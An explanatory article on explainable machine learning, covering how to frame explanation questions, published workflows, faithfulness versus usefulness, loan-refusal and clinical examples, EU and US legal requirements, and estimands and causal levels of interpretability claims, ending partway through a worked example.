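# How to Produce and Check Explanations of Machine Learning Models

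## What a model explanation is and what steps produce one

A machine learning model is a program that learns from data how to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as an approval or a refusal. An explanation of a model answers a question about why the model behaves as it does. The field that develops explanation methods is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. It grew out of concern that many accurate models, especially deep neural networks, consist of many numerical parameters that mean nothing to a person inspecting them one at a time.

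Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition of an explanation (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026, *Position*, International Conference on Machine Learning). Part of the difficulty is that people want different things from the same model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of a doctor who wants to see known cases similar to the patient's, a regulator who wants to know whether a system as a whole complies with the law, and a developer who wants to know where a model is less confident. An explanation question therefore includes both the specific thing someone wants to know about a model and what they will use the answer for.

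### One refused loan, several questions

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an automated system that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old applicant with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. Suppose the bank's model gives one point for every $1,000 of income and two points for every $1,000 in the account, and approves loans at 78 points or more. She gets 50 + 8 = 58 points.

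If the applicant asks what mattered most, the answer depends on whom she is compared with. Compared with an average applicant, who has an income of $70,000 and a balance of $9,000, she loses 20 points for her income and 10 for her balance, so income mattered more. Compared with a typical successful applicant, who has an income of $55,000 and a balance of $14,000, she loses 5 points for her income and 20 for her balance, so balance mattered more. Both calculations use the same model, and both are correct.

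She may instead ask what would have to change. Another $10,000 in the account would bring her to exactly 78 points, and so would another $20,000 of income. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave this kind of answer its standard form: the bank refused the loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have offered it had the income been £45,000. The paper also suggests that telling a person about several different possible changes may help more than giving only the smallest one.

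Neither calculation shows which training cases led to the refusal. The model's point values came from past loans, so an answer would be a list of the loans that, if left out of the training data, would have noticeably changed her score. These might be a run of defaults among customers with small balances.

Real systems can mix such answers in one notice. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) shows a demonstration credit system that does this. Its refusal notice lists three factors that must all improve, including the average age of the applicant's accounts, which must rise from 73 months to 80. It ranks a different factor, the time since the last credit inquiry, as the most important to improve first. The system would still refuse an applicant who improved only the top-ranked factor.

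Even a correct answer is guaranteed only for the model and other inputs used to calculate it, which its reader may not realize. The applicant told to reach $14,000 might expect a pay rise to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. By then her income and age will both differ from those in the calculation. The simple points rule would still approve her, but a complex model might not. The bank may also have replaced the model in the meantime. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that counterfactual explanations assume the model stays the same.

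### Families of method

Each family of methods computes one kind of information about a model. Most methods are post hoc, meaning they analyse a model after its training. A local explanation explains a single output, such as one refusal, while a global explanation explains the model's behaviour as a whole, which a bank executive would want to know.

- Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output, relative to a reference input or distribution called the baseline. SHAP, a common family of software, builds on the Shapley value, which averages a feature's added contribution over all the orders in which one could reveal the features.
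- A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would give a different output. The person who produces it has to define "small", for instance by setting a cost for each change.
- A surrogate is a simpler model that gives the same answers as the original on chosen questions, either near one input or across many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea and treats every explanation as a surrogate of some kind.
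- Example and training-data methods point to cases instead of features. Some find past cases similar to the one at hand, and others estimate how much each training record contributed to an output.
- A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a piece of information, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A successful probe shows that the information is present, which leaves open whether the network uses it.
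- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large stock. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept a person can recognise.
- Ablation removes the signal of an internal component, and activation patching replaces it with the signal from another input, to see what changes in the output. Researchers use both to find a circuit, a subset of components that carries out a given behaviour.
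- Models that are interpretable by design have a decision process that a person can follow directly. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, cite a model of stroke risk, built from the records of 12,586 patients, that consists of seven if-then statements.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that anyone who offers an interpretable model should still state which question its structure answers. For example, the seven stroke rules show how the model ranks a patient's risk, but not which patients in the training data gave rise to a rule.

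### Faithfulness and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model, judged on the quantity it is meant to report. Usefulness is how much the explanation improves what its reader does. Chen and colleagues separate the two because evaluators often confuse them and take a good faithfulness score as evidence that an explanation is useful.

Faithfulness and usefulness call for different tests. The advice to reach $14,000 is faithful if the model approves the same application with $14,000 in the account, which anyone with access to the model can check in one run. Whether the advice helps the applicant depends on what she can save and how she reads the figure, which running the model can't show. Moshkovitz and colleagues give cases where faithfulness and usefulness diverge. A counterfactual that requires an applicant to change her age may describe the model perfectly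 but be of no use to her. A heat map over a mammogram may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found, and so add nothing to the diagnosis. Conversely, a summary that gives up some accuracy may serve its reader better than an exact account.

Faithfulness can also mean more than one thing. Researchers have proposed testing heat maps of this kind by randomising the model, disturbing the input, and retraining the model on altered data. Each test checks a different property, so a method can pass one and fail another. Calling a method faithful therefore means little without specifying the property measured.

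A faithful explanation can still mislead about the world if the model is wrong. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well the explanation captures what the model learned. A model they cite as an example of a design whose parts a person can interpret separately also illustrates this distinction. Researchers built it from the records of 14,199 patients to predict the risk of death from pneumonia. When they inspected the effect of each feature, they saw that the model associated asthma with a lower risk. Patients with asthma in fact face a higher risk, but hospitals had treated them aggressively and successfully, and the data recorded the good outcomes without the care that led to them. Because the explanation described the model accurately, the researchers could find and correct an error that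 might have given patients with asthma lower priority for admission.

An explanation can be plausible without meeting either standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects studies in which feature attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders gave plausible-looking results on networks that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

### Five published workflows

Several groups have described explanation as a series of steps. The workflow of Murdoch and colleagues covers a whole data project, from choosing the problem to analysing the finished model. Chen and colleagues compare explanation with medical diagnosis, where an X-ray can show a fracture and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a general understanding of the patient's health. They therefore begin with a target use case, a real task narrow enough to test whether an explanation helped with it. Finding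 out whether an image model recognises tennis rackets by the person holding them is narrow enough, but "debugging" is too broad.

The other three workflows come from different lines of work. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, wrote for product designers and tried their process with a team building a system to predict medical emergencies. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, wrote for scientists who want to learn about the world through a model, rather than for auditors who want to check the model itself. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described how researchers find circuits inside language models.

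| Workflow | Steps | Return to earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Murdoch and colleagues | Define the problem, data and audience; build the model; analyse the model | If the answers fall short, change the problem, the data or the model |
| Chen and colleagues | Define the target use case; select methods; evaluate faithfulness, then usefulness | Results guide the choice of method in later studies |
| Liao and colleagues | Elicit users' questions; group and rank them; match them to methods; design and evaluate | The last step repeats, and new questions can enter |
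| Freiesleben and colleagues | Formalise the question; establish that a model could answer it; define the quantity to compute; estimate it; quantify the uncertainty | None among the five steps, though rounds of auditing should come first |
| Conmy and colleagues | Choose a behaviour, dataset and metric; choose the level of detail; patch the network to remove unneeded parts | Repeat with a different dataset or level of detail, then test what each part does |

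All five procedures set the question before any computation, but they differ after that. Only Freiesleben and colleagues use separate steps to define the quantity that would answer the question, which statisticians call the estimand, and to estimate it from limited data. At the second step, they also ask whether even the best possible model could supply the answer, which can end a hopeless project early. Their procedure has no step for a reader because the reader is the scientist who runs it. Liao and colleagues evaluate a design against users' needs, ideally with users' feedback, but have no separate step for checking that the explanation is true of the model. Only Chen and colleagues explicitly require testing both whether an explanation meets users' needs and whether it is true of the model.

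The workflows combine into one sequence of steps. The first is to state the question and its purpose. The next are to turn the question into a measurable quantity and choose a method that computes it. Three checks follow, which test whether the result is being treated as the answer to a different question, whether it is true of the model, and whether readers do better with it than without it. The last step is to revise, or to stop and report.

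The steps often have to be repeated because a problem found late can come from an earlier step. If the bank's applicants keep reading a required balance as a promise about next year, clearer wording may not be enough, and the bank may have to answer their actual question, which is what will get them a loan next year. In companies, returning to earlier steps also involves discussion between colleagues. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and concluded that colleagues in different roles negotiate what counts as an adequate account of a model.

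### How people choose and check explanations now

Common practice is looser than any of these workflows. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post hoc methods, and asked each about a recent project. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing their method. Eighteen said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and 10 cited rigorous research behind it. Twenty-four used feature attribution, the most common family of methods, and between them they named 16 different techniques.

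Checking varied just as much. Fifteen respondents compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks suited to their problem, 12 used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study. Eight did not evaluate correctness, and five of them assumed that the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Matching expectations is a poor test, because explanations matter most when the model does something unexpected. Of the 34 respondents, 15 (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users.

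Researchers have published many methods for explaining models but less guidance on choosing among them. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences. By its labels, 77% of the papers offered a new method as their main contribution, 56% tested faithfulness, 11% formally defined what they meant by explanation or interpretability, and 11% reported a user study.

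Both sets of figures have limits. The survey is small, and its respondents chose to take part, so it probably overrepresents people who found explanations worthwhile. About seven in ten worked in academia, so the answers are weak evidence about banks or hospitals. The labels for the papers record what each paper claims, not whether the claim is sound. To check the labels, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with the language model on 22 of them (88%). With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The sample also provides roughly one check for each of the 20 questions, too few to reveal an error specific to one of them. An error rate near 12% matters little for a figure of 77% but could substantially change a figure of 11%.

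The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. New methods also dominated when the researchers applied the same procedure to papers from one computer vision conference and one language processing conference. User studies were more common at those two conferences, at just under 20%. The count excludes human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are even more common.

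Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should prioritize definitions and evaluation over more ad hoc methods. They consider three objections: existing methods may be too flawed to build foundations on, quick experiments may help practitioners sooner, and theory may follow practice, as it did in deep learning. They reply to the third that rising predictive performance gave deep learning a clear signal of progress, which explanation research lacks.

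Their survey gives some support to the second objection. Twenty-six of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, mostly without any formal procedure. But these are the respondents' own judgements, and earlier research found that data scientists can be enthusiastic about explanation tools they misunderstand. Measuring how much the explanations actually helped would require testing what people do with them.

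## Setting the question

People who want an explanation often start with a request such as "make it explainable" or "debug it", which doesn't specify what to compute or how to recognise a good answer. A written question can specify both if it records who is asking, what decision the answer will inform, and whether the question concerns one output or the whole model. It should also record what alternative the asker has in mind and which answer would change the decision.

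### What the question has to settle

It helps to begin with the decision the explanation will inform. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and other user-experience staff who worked on AI products at IBM. One had worked on a tool that warns supply chain managers of late deliveries. The managers wanted to know why the tool predicted a delay because the reason determined what they did next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. An explanation for these managers therefore has to separate the causes they can act on from those they can't. If they would do the same thing whatever the cause, they wouldn't need an explanation to decide.

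The decision usually shows whether the question is about one output or the whole model. Another designer described a tool for managing sales inventory. The company using it wanted to know which product attributes mattered most overall, so that it could ask manufacturers to record them, which is a global question. A buyer who wonders why the tool expects one pair of jeans to sell badly has a local question. New users tend to ask what data a model learned from and what its output is for, while experienced users tend to ask about individual results that surprise them.

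Because people tend to ask "why" when something surprises them, their questions usually have an unspoken second half, "rather than what I expected". In the inventory tool, an explanation method attributed a pair of jeans' predicted poor sales to its boot cut. The designer found this unsatisfying because it left open whether a skinny cut would have done any better. The model has no record of what the user expected, so the user has to state the alternative. For the refused loan applicant, whether income or balance mattered more depended on the comparison chosen.

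### Asking the people who will use the answer

The people who will use an answer are a good source of questions, but they may need help putting them into words. Liao and colleagues developed a way to draw out these questions, working with the team building the hospital system, which predicts a patient's risk of events such as an unplanned admission. They interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, four recruited through the company and five in the hospital, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviews had four steps.

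1. The interviewers asked how participants currently assess patients' risks and what they do to prevent unplanned admissions.
2. They asked how an AI system could help, and gave some participants a general description of what such systems can predict. Participants settled on a system that would flag high-risk patients and help to choose an intervention.
3. They asked for questions in three ways: what participants would want to understand about the system, what they would want it to answer when they looked at a patient's predicted risk, and what else it would have to answer before they trusted it or felt comfortable using it.
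4. Where the reason was not obvious, they asked why the participant wanted to know and what a good answer would look like.

The first two steps matter because people can't easily say what they would ask about a system until they know what it would do for them. If participants picture different tasks, their questions are also harder to combine. For an unfamiliar kind of system, Liao and colleagues suggest showing people scenarios or a rough prototype first.

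The interviews produced 54 questions, an average of six per participant, with a range from three to 12. The team sorted them using a question bank, a list of typical questions people ask about AI systems, divided into nine categories. The participant who asked 12 questions had worked extensively with AI systems, and her questions fell into six of the categories. Such experience affected both the number and variety of questions people asked.

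| Category | What the person wants to know | Her questions |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did the model give this output? | Four, including what the patient's main risk factors are |
| Why not | Why did it not give a different output? | None |
| What if | What would the output be if this input changed? | None |
| How to be that | What would have to change to get a different output? | Two, including how she could adjust the patient's care |
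| How to still be this | What could change without altering the output? | One, about similar patients who did badly |
| Global how | How does the model work overall? | Two: which algorithm it uses, and why that one |
| Data | What did the model learn from? | Two, about the demographics and medical conditions of patients in the training data |
| Output | What does the model produce, and how should people use it? | One, about the patient's risk and possible outcomes |
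| Performance | How well does the model work, and where does it fail? | None |

All nine participants asked why the model gave a prediction or what put a patient at risk. Six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data, and four asked about performance. The team made these four categories its priorities and ranked them by the number of questions in each. This ranking gives more weight to participants who asked more questions, and one person asked 12 of the 54. Counting people instead of questions avoids this problem, although neither count measures which answer would matter most to a patient's care.

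The reasons behind the questions mattered as much as the categories. The team drew five design requirements from these reasons, and a single "why" question could relate to four of them: learning something new about the patient, choosing the next step, deciding whether to spend more time on the patient, and judging whether the prediction was reliable. An answer that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

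The team's first answer to "how to be that" listed the changes that would most reduce a patient's predicted risk, but these included changes to past emergency visits, which nobody can undo. Although the list fitted the category, it did not serve the purpose of finding a practical next step. One clinician had warned in the interviews that suggestions must be actionable: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The team then excluded features it considered unchangeable and linked others to something a clinician could do, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine.

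Because the team had recorded the purpose, it caught this problem before building the final system. But the published case omits the final round of user research for proprietary reasons, so it provides no evidence on whether clinicians then made better decisions.

### Using a question bank

A team that can't interview many users can use a question bank as a checklist, such as the nine-category one from the IBM interviews. Liao and colleagues started with questions that existing explanation methods could answer, added categories for data, output and performance, and then used what the designers told them to look for gaps. Of the 170 user questions, 46 (27%) fell outside the categories. Twenty-two of these were specific to one product. The rest included questions about how a system changes over time and what its technical terms mean. A list that starts from the available methods can therefore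 miss much of what people want to know. The designers were also reporting users' questions secondhand and might have forgotten or reworded some.

In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud as they searched museum collections with an AI image search tool. Three researchers then matched the remarks to questions in the bank, and found some questions hard to tell apart. "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" often fitted the same remark. Both belong to the "global how" category, so the overlap matters less to a team that only needs the categories.

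Vague wording also caused difficulty. The researchers had to decide, for example, that "What is the source of the data?" meant the training data and not the museum images on the screen. They recommend that a team agree on written definitions for its own system before using the bank. The hospital team had to translate clinicians' specific questions, about "sensitivity and specificity" or a patient's other illnesses, into the bank's general terms.

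Sipos and colleagues added a category for the user interface and 11 questions, including where a recommended image comes from, who is responsible for the system, and whether it learns from the user's actions. No explanation method would help with many of these questions, which need a label or a page of documentation. All the participants were art historians using the same tool, so other groups may reveal different gaps.

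The largest of these banks covers the whole process of building a model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) lists 112 questions about the data, the setup of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output and the model's quality. Examples are "Are the data good enough?", "How is the model quality measured?" and "Where does the model make mistakes?" For each main question, the paper suggests methods and identifies the intended users, who may be data analysts, data scientists or domain experts such as doctors.

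The extra questions are useful reminders, since a fault in the data or the choice of quality measure can make an explanation of the output irrelevant. How the question bank matches questions to users is less convincing. It lists questions about data characteristics and about where the model makes mistakes for analysts and data scientists only. In the hospital interviews, five of the nine clinicians asked about the training data, and some wanted to know which patients the model might serve worse. A team that relied on the bank's matching could have left out two of the four categories that the hospital team prioritized.

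### Narrowing a request to debug a model

A request can be too broad even when it comes from someone who knows a great deal about the model. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical data scientist who wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs. "Debugging" could mean looking for odd behaviour in rare cases, or for spurious correlations, where a model relies on something that merely tends to accompany the object it should detect. When asked, the data scientist says the worry is that the model may be relying on accompanying objects. That rules out the first meaning, but "find spurious correlations" is still too broad because a photograph contains many objects.

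A specific suspicion narrows the question further. Most tennis rackets in photographs appear with a player, so the model might detect a racket whenever the photograph contains a person in the right pose. The question is then whether the model uses the player to detect the racket, which is specific enough to test. If the model stops detecting the racket when an editor removes the player from the photograph, it was relying at least partly on the player.

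Chen and colleagues treat the opposite correlation as a different problem. Suppose that rackets and skis almost never appear together, and that the model has learned to treat skis as evidence against a racket. To test for this, the team would need photographs containing both, and it has hardly any. It could paste skis into tennis photographs, but the model might then be reacting to an image unlike anything in its training data. The team has plenty of photographs of players with rackets to start from. A method that works well for the player could therefore fail for the skis, so a study of one would be poor evidence about the other.

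A narrow question can miss other problems. If the answer to the racket question is "no", the model may still rely on the net or the colour of the court. The team can ask about those next, and the answers will be easier to interpret than a single verdict on whether the model has "bugs". To choose which suspicion to test first, the team needs to discuss what data it has, how it built the model, and who knows enough about the subject to judge the results.

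### Auditing a model and learning about the world

The racket question is about the model. Other people use a model to learn about whatever produced its data. For example, a researcher might want to know how pupils' language grades relate to their mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues call the first purpose model audit and the second scientific inference, and argue that they require opposite attitudes. An auditor already has facts or standards to judge the model by and looks for places where it departs from them. A scientist hopes to learn something new from the model, and so has to trust it.

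The pneumonia model links asthma to a lower risk of death. An auditor sees this link as an error, but a scientist who trusted the model might wrongly conclude that asthma protects patients. For this reason, Freiesleben and colleagues put auditing first.

The purpose also affects which inputs are worth examining. An auditor may want to know how a credit model treats an applicant with no income and a million dollars in the bank, because a strange output could reveal a flaw. A scientist learns little from that output if such applicants hardly exist, because the model had almost no examples of them to learn from.

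Many practical questions mix the two purposes. When the clinicians asked how to reduce a patient's risk, they wanted to change what happened to the patient. A method can find which inputs would lower the model's prediction, but changing those inputs would lower the patient's risk only if the model's associations reflect what causes admissions. Freiesleben and colleagues limit even scientific inference of this kind to associations unless the scientist can justify further assumptions. A written question should therefore specify whether "risk" means the model's prediction or the patient's actual risk.

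### When the law sets the question

For some decisions, the law partly determines what an explanation must contain. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just tell her that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The rule thus requires a local explanation based on factors the lender actually used, but it doesn't require the lender to tell her what would have secured approval.

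The rule also leaves the comparison partly open. Under its official commentary, a lender using a scoring system may give as reasons the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. For the applicant with 58 points, the main reason is income under the first method, but it is her balance under the second if applicants near the pass mark of 78 resemble the typical successful applicant, who scored 83. Two lenders with the same model could therefore follow the rule and send her different main reasons.

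European Union law requires something broader. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that organisations base on output from most of the high-risk systems the Act lists. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, points out that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A bank would have to tell a refused applicant whether the model's score determined the decision or a loan officer weighed it against other evidence, so a list of feature scores would not be enough.

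It is less clear when this right takes effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, changed the Act's timetable. The amended text, as given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, makes the Act apply generally from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. On that reading, people already have the right. But under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that its credit model is not legally a high-risk system until then, so Article 86 does not yet cover it.

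### When a simpler check is enough

Writing a question down sometimes reveals that answering it doesn't require an explanation method. Chen and colleagues expect a team to show that ordinary diagnostics are not enough before it uses such a method.

A confidence score may be enough for a reader deciding whether to rely on a particular prediction. Paterakis and colleagues describe an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations of individual recommendations did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing the model's confidence alone. The explanations also made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. But users often don't know what to do with confidence scores, and designers in the IBM interviews repeatedly dismissed them for this reason. A score is more useful with a rule for acting on it, such as which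 cases need a second opinion.

An error breakdown directly shows where a model fails by comparing error rates across groups of cases with known outcomes. Clinicians in the hospital study asked which patients the model might serve worse. The engineers doubted that general statements about the model's limitations would apply widely or be useful, so they displayed the uncertainty of each prediction instead. That helps with an individual patient, but a model can be confident and wrong about a whole group. Error rates by group would have better answered the clinicians' question, if each group had enough patients.

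Other questions need only a plain test, such as running the loan model again with a higher balance. For the racket question, the test is to see how often the detector finds rackets in photographs without players. If it does as well as usual, the suspicion loses most of its force. If it does worse, the missing player may not be the cause, because a racket on a shop shelf differs from one on a court in its background and lighting too. The team would then have good reason to use a method that isolates the effect of the player, and its written question might read:

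The data scientist responsible for the detector must decide whether to release it or first retrain it with more photographs of rackets without players. A simple test has shown that the model misses more rackets in photographs without players, but those photographs also have different backgrounds, so the absence of players may not be the cause. The data scientist therefore asks how often the model finds a racket only because a player is there, among test photographs that show both. Each photograph is compared with a copy in which an editor has removed the player and left the racket and background unchanged. The question covers this version of the model across all such photographs, not any single photograph or how often rackets and players appear together in the world. The team will retrain the model if removing the player makes it miss more than one in 20 of the rackets it had found, and will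 release it otherwise.

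## Turning the question into a quantity that can be measured

The written question about tennis rackets concerns rackets that the detector finds beside a player. The estimand is the share of these rackets that the detector misses once an editor has removed the player. It is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it without error.

The team can't edit every photograph, so it works with a sample. Suppose it edits 400 photographs and the detector then misses 40 of the rackets. The procedure of editing a sample and counting the misses is the estimator, and its result, 10%, is the estimate. Another sample would give a slightly different figure, and the true proportion is probably between about 7% and 13%. The team decided in advance to retrain the model if the proportion was above 5%, so the estimate is precise enough to act on.

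A larger sample would narrow the range, but more data can't settle every question. Suppose the team had only unedited photographs, in which every racket on a court has a player holding it and every other racket lies on a shop shelf. A detector that relies on the player and a detector that relies on the court would miss the same rackets, and the team couldn't tell them apart even with a million more such photographs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't separate an equivalence class. An estimand is identifiable if all the hypotheses that fit the evidence give it the same value. The two hypotheses here give different values, because removing the player would affect only the detector that relies on the player. The edited copies make the proportion identifiable, provided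 that the editing changes nothing except the player.

### The student-grades case

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate their five steps with an imagined researcher, Laura, who wants to know how pupils' language skills relate to their mathematics skills. She uses real records from two Portuguese state schools. The records include pupils' grades in both subjects, from 0 to 20, and attributes such as age, study time and parents' education.

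Laura first fits a straight line. It predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a pupil with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55, and adds 0.77 for each further point. The slope answers her question directly if the relationship is a straight line. She then trains a neural network on all the attributes. Its mean squared error on pupils not used in training is 8.9, against 16.0 for the line, so a typical error falls from about four grade points to three. But the effect of each weight in the network depends on all the others, so no single weight measures how the two grades are related, and Laura has to get her answer from the model as a whole.

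She first replaces "skills" with grades and writes the question as E[Y | P], the average mathematics grade Y among pupils with a given Portuguese grade P. The estimand is therefore a curve, with one average for each Portuguese grade. Writing it down rules out other quantities she might have meant, such as how much worse the predictions would be without the Portuguese grade.

Next, she checks whether even a perfect model could supply this curve. The model with the lowest possible squared error predicts the average mathematics grade of pupils who match in every attribute. In symbols, it is m(P, R) = E[Y | P, R], where R stands for all the attributes other than the Portuguese grade. This is more detailed than Laura needs, but a result in probability known as the tower rule connects the two. It states that the average for a group equals the average of its subgroups' averages, weighted by their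 size:

E[Y | P] = E[ E[Y | P, R] | P ] = E[ m(P, R) | P ]

Suppose study time were the only other attribute. Among pupils with a 14 in Portuguese, 60% study a lot and average 13 in mathematics, while 40% study little and average 10. Their overall mathematics average is then 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 10 = 11.8. A perfect model supplies the 13 and the 10, so Laura's question is identifiable if she also knows how common each kind of pupil is at each Portuguese grade.

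The weights have to come from pupils with that grade. If only 30% of all pupils study a lot, school-wide weights would give 0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 10 = 10.9, which is not the average for pupils with a 14. The training objective also matters, because a model with the lowest possible absolute error predicts medians, and subgroup medians don't generally average to the mean of the whole group.

In the third step, Laura applies the same calculation to her actual network. For each Portuguese grade, she averages the network's predictions over the other attributes of pupils with that grade, which produces a conditional partial dependence plot. Small errors in the network cause only small errors in the resulting curve.

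Laura doesn't know the exact mix of pupils at each grade, so in her fourth step she estimates it from the records. For a grade of 14, she averages the network's predictions for all records with a 14. Some grades have very few pupils, so she adds six copies of the data, shifting every Portuguese grade up or down by one, two or three points. The estimate for 14 then also draws on pupils who scored between 11 and 17. She justifies the shifts on the grounds that pupils' performance varies from day to day and teachers mark inconsistently. A researcher who considered grades more reliable would shift them less and get a different curve.

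The fifth step is to work out how far the curve could be from the truth. Write g(m) for the curve that a perfect model would give, g(m̂) for the exact curve of Laura's network, and ĝ(m̂) for the curve she calculated from limited records. There are two sources of error:

- Model error is the distance between g(m) and g(m̂), and arises because the network is imperfect.
- Estimation error is the distance between g(m̂) and ĝ(m̂), and arises because the records are limited.

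The expected square of each error is the sum of a squared bias and a variance. Estimation error has no bias, because Laura's averages are correct on average over many samples. She can estimate its variance by repeating the calculation on different samples of the records. For model error, she can retrain the network on different samples to see how much the curve varies, but she can't detect bias this way, because the networks could all err in the same direction. The confidence bands that cover both errors therefore assume that the learning method has no bias, which Freiesleben and colleagues call a strong and untestable assumption.

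The curve shows a strong relationship only for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17. The 95% bands are narrow in that range and wide outside it, and most of their width comes from model error. Laura can trust the relationship between 8 and 17, but she can't conclude that language skills matter less for the weakest and strongest pupils, because the bands there are too wide to rule out a strong relationship.

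Even where the bands are narrow, the curve describes only an association, so a school usually can't use it to find out whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues describe an exception, which the made-up figures illustrate. If study time is the only thing that influences both grades, the school-wide weights give the right answer to a causal question, though they were wrong for Laura's. The 10.9 they produce is then the average mathematics grade pupils would get if every pupil's Portuguese grade became 14 while study time stayed the same. The 11.8 is higher because pupils who earn a 14 tend to study more.

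### Three levels of causal question

Laura's question is about an association, and the school's is about the effect of an intervention. A third kind concerns a single case, such as whether a particular pupil would have done better in mathematics if she had been tutored in Portuguese when she was young. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged the three kinds on a ladder, where each level needs stronger evidence than the one below.

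Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to the inside of language models. Their main example is refusal, where a model declines a request, usually because the request is harmful. Some users write prompts called jailbreaks to make a model comply anyway.

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does an activation predict refusal? | Someone can read off from this layer whether the model will refuse | The model represents or computes refusal in this layer |
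| Intervention | Does changing the activation change refusal? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the one mechanism for refusal, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, would a different activation have made the model refuse? | The change would have made the model refuse in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

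At the level of association, the quantity to measure is the difference between p(refusal | h), the probability of refusal given an activation h, and p(refusal), the overall probability. This difference can be large even if h has no effect on refusal. For example, an early layer might detect violent words, and this might both change h and trigger refusal by a separate route. A probe on h would then predict refusal well, but changing h would not affect whether the model refuses.

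The intervention level replaces p(refusal | h) with p(refusal | do(h := h′)), where "do" means that the experimenter sets the activation to a chosen value h′. The estimand depends on the choice of h′. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they take on other capital-city questions, the preference barely changed. Those values were nearly the same for every question. The model depends on the signal from these neurons, but there is no evidence that the signal carries information about any particular city. "The effect of these neurons" could therefore mean a 27% reduction or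 almost no change, depending on h′.

To answer a counterfactual question, a researcher must infer from the recorded run what else produced the output, change the activation, and then recalculate the output with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching carries out only the second of these steps, because it includes no model of what to hold fixed.

How much this matters depends on the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network as a complete causal model whose only outside influence is its input. Under that description, a researcher can find out what the model would have done with a different activation by rerunning the prompt with that activation changed and any random choices held fixed. It is much harder to say what the model would have done if it had recognised the request as harmful, because recognising harm might involve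 many activations, and nobody knows in advance which would have been different.

### Queries, allowed explanations and error

Laura's estimand was the answer to one question, but many explanations have to answer a range of questions about a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general form for such tasks, with three parts:

- a distribution of queries, which sets the questions the explanation has to answer and how much each one counts
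- a class of allowed explanations, such as all linear probes or all circuits
- an error measure D, which gives the size of the mistake when an explanation answers a query wrongly.

The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = E[ D(true answer, explanation's answer) ]

Suppose, for example, that someone wants to explain the bank's points model with a single rule about the account balance. The queries are the decisions on four applicants, each counting equally, and the error is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.

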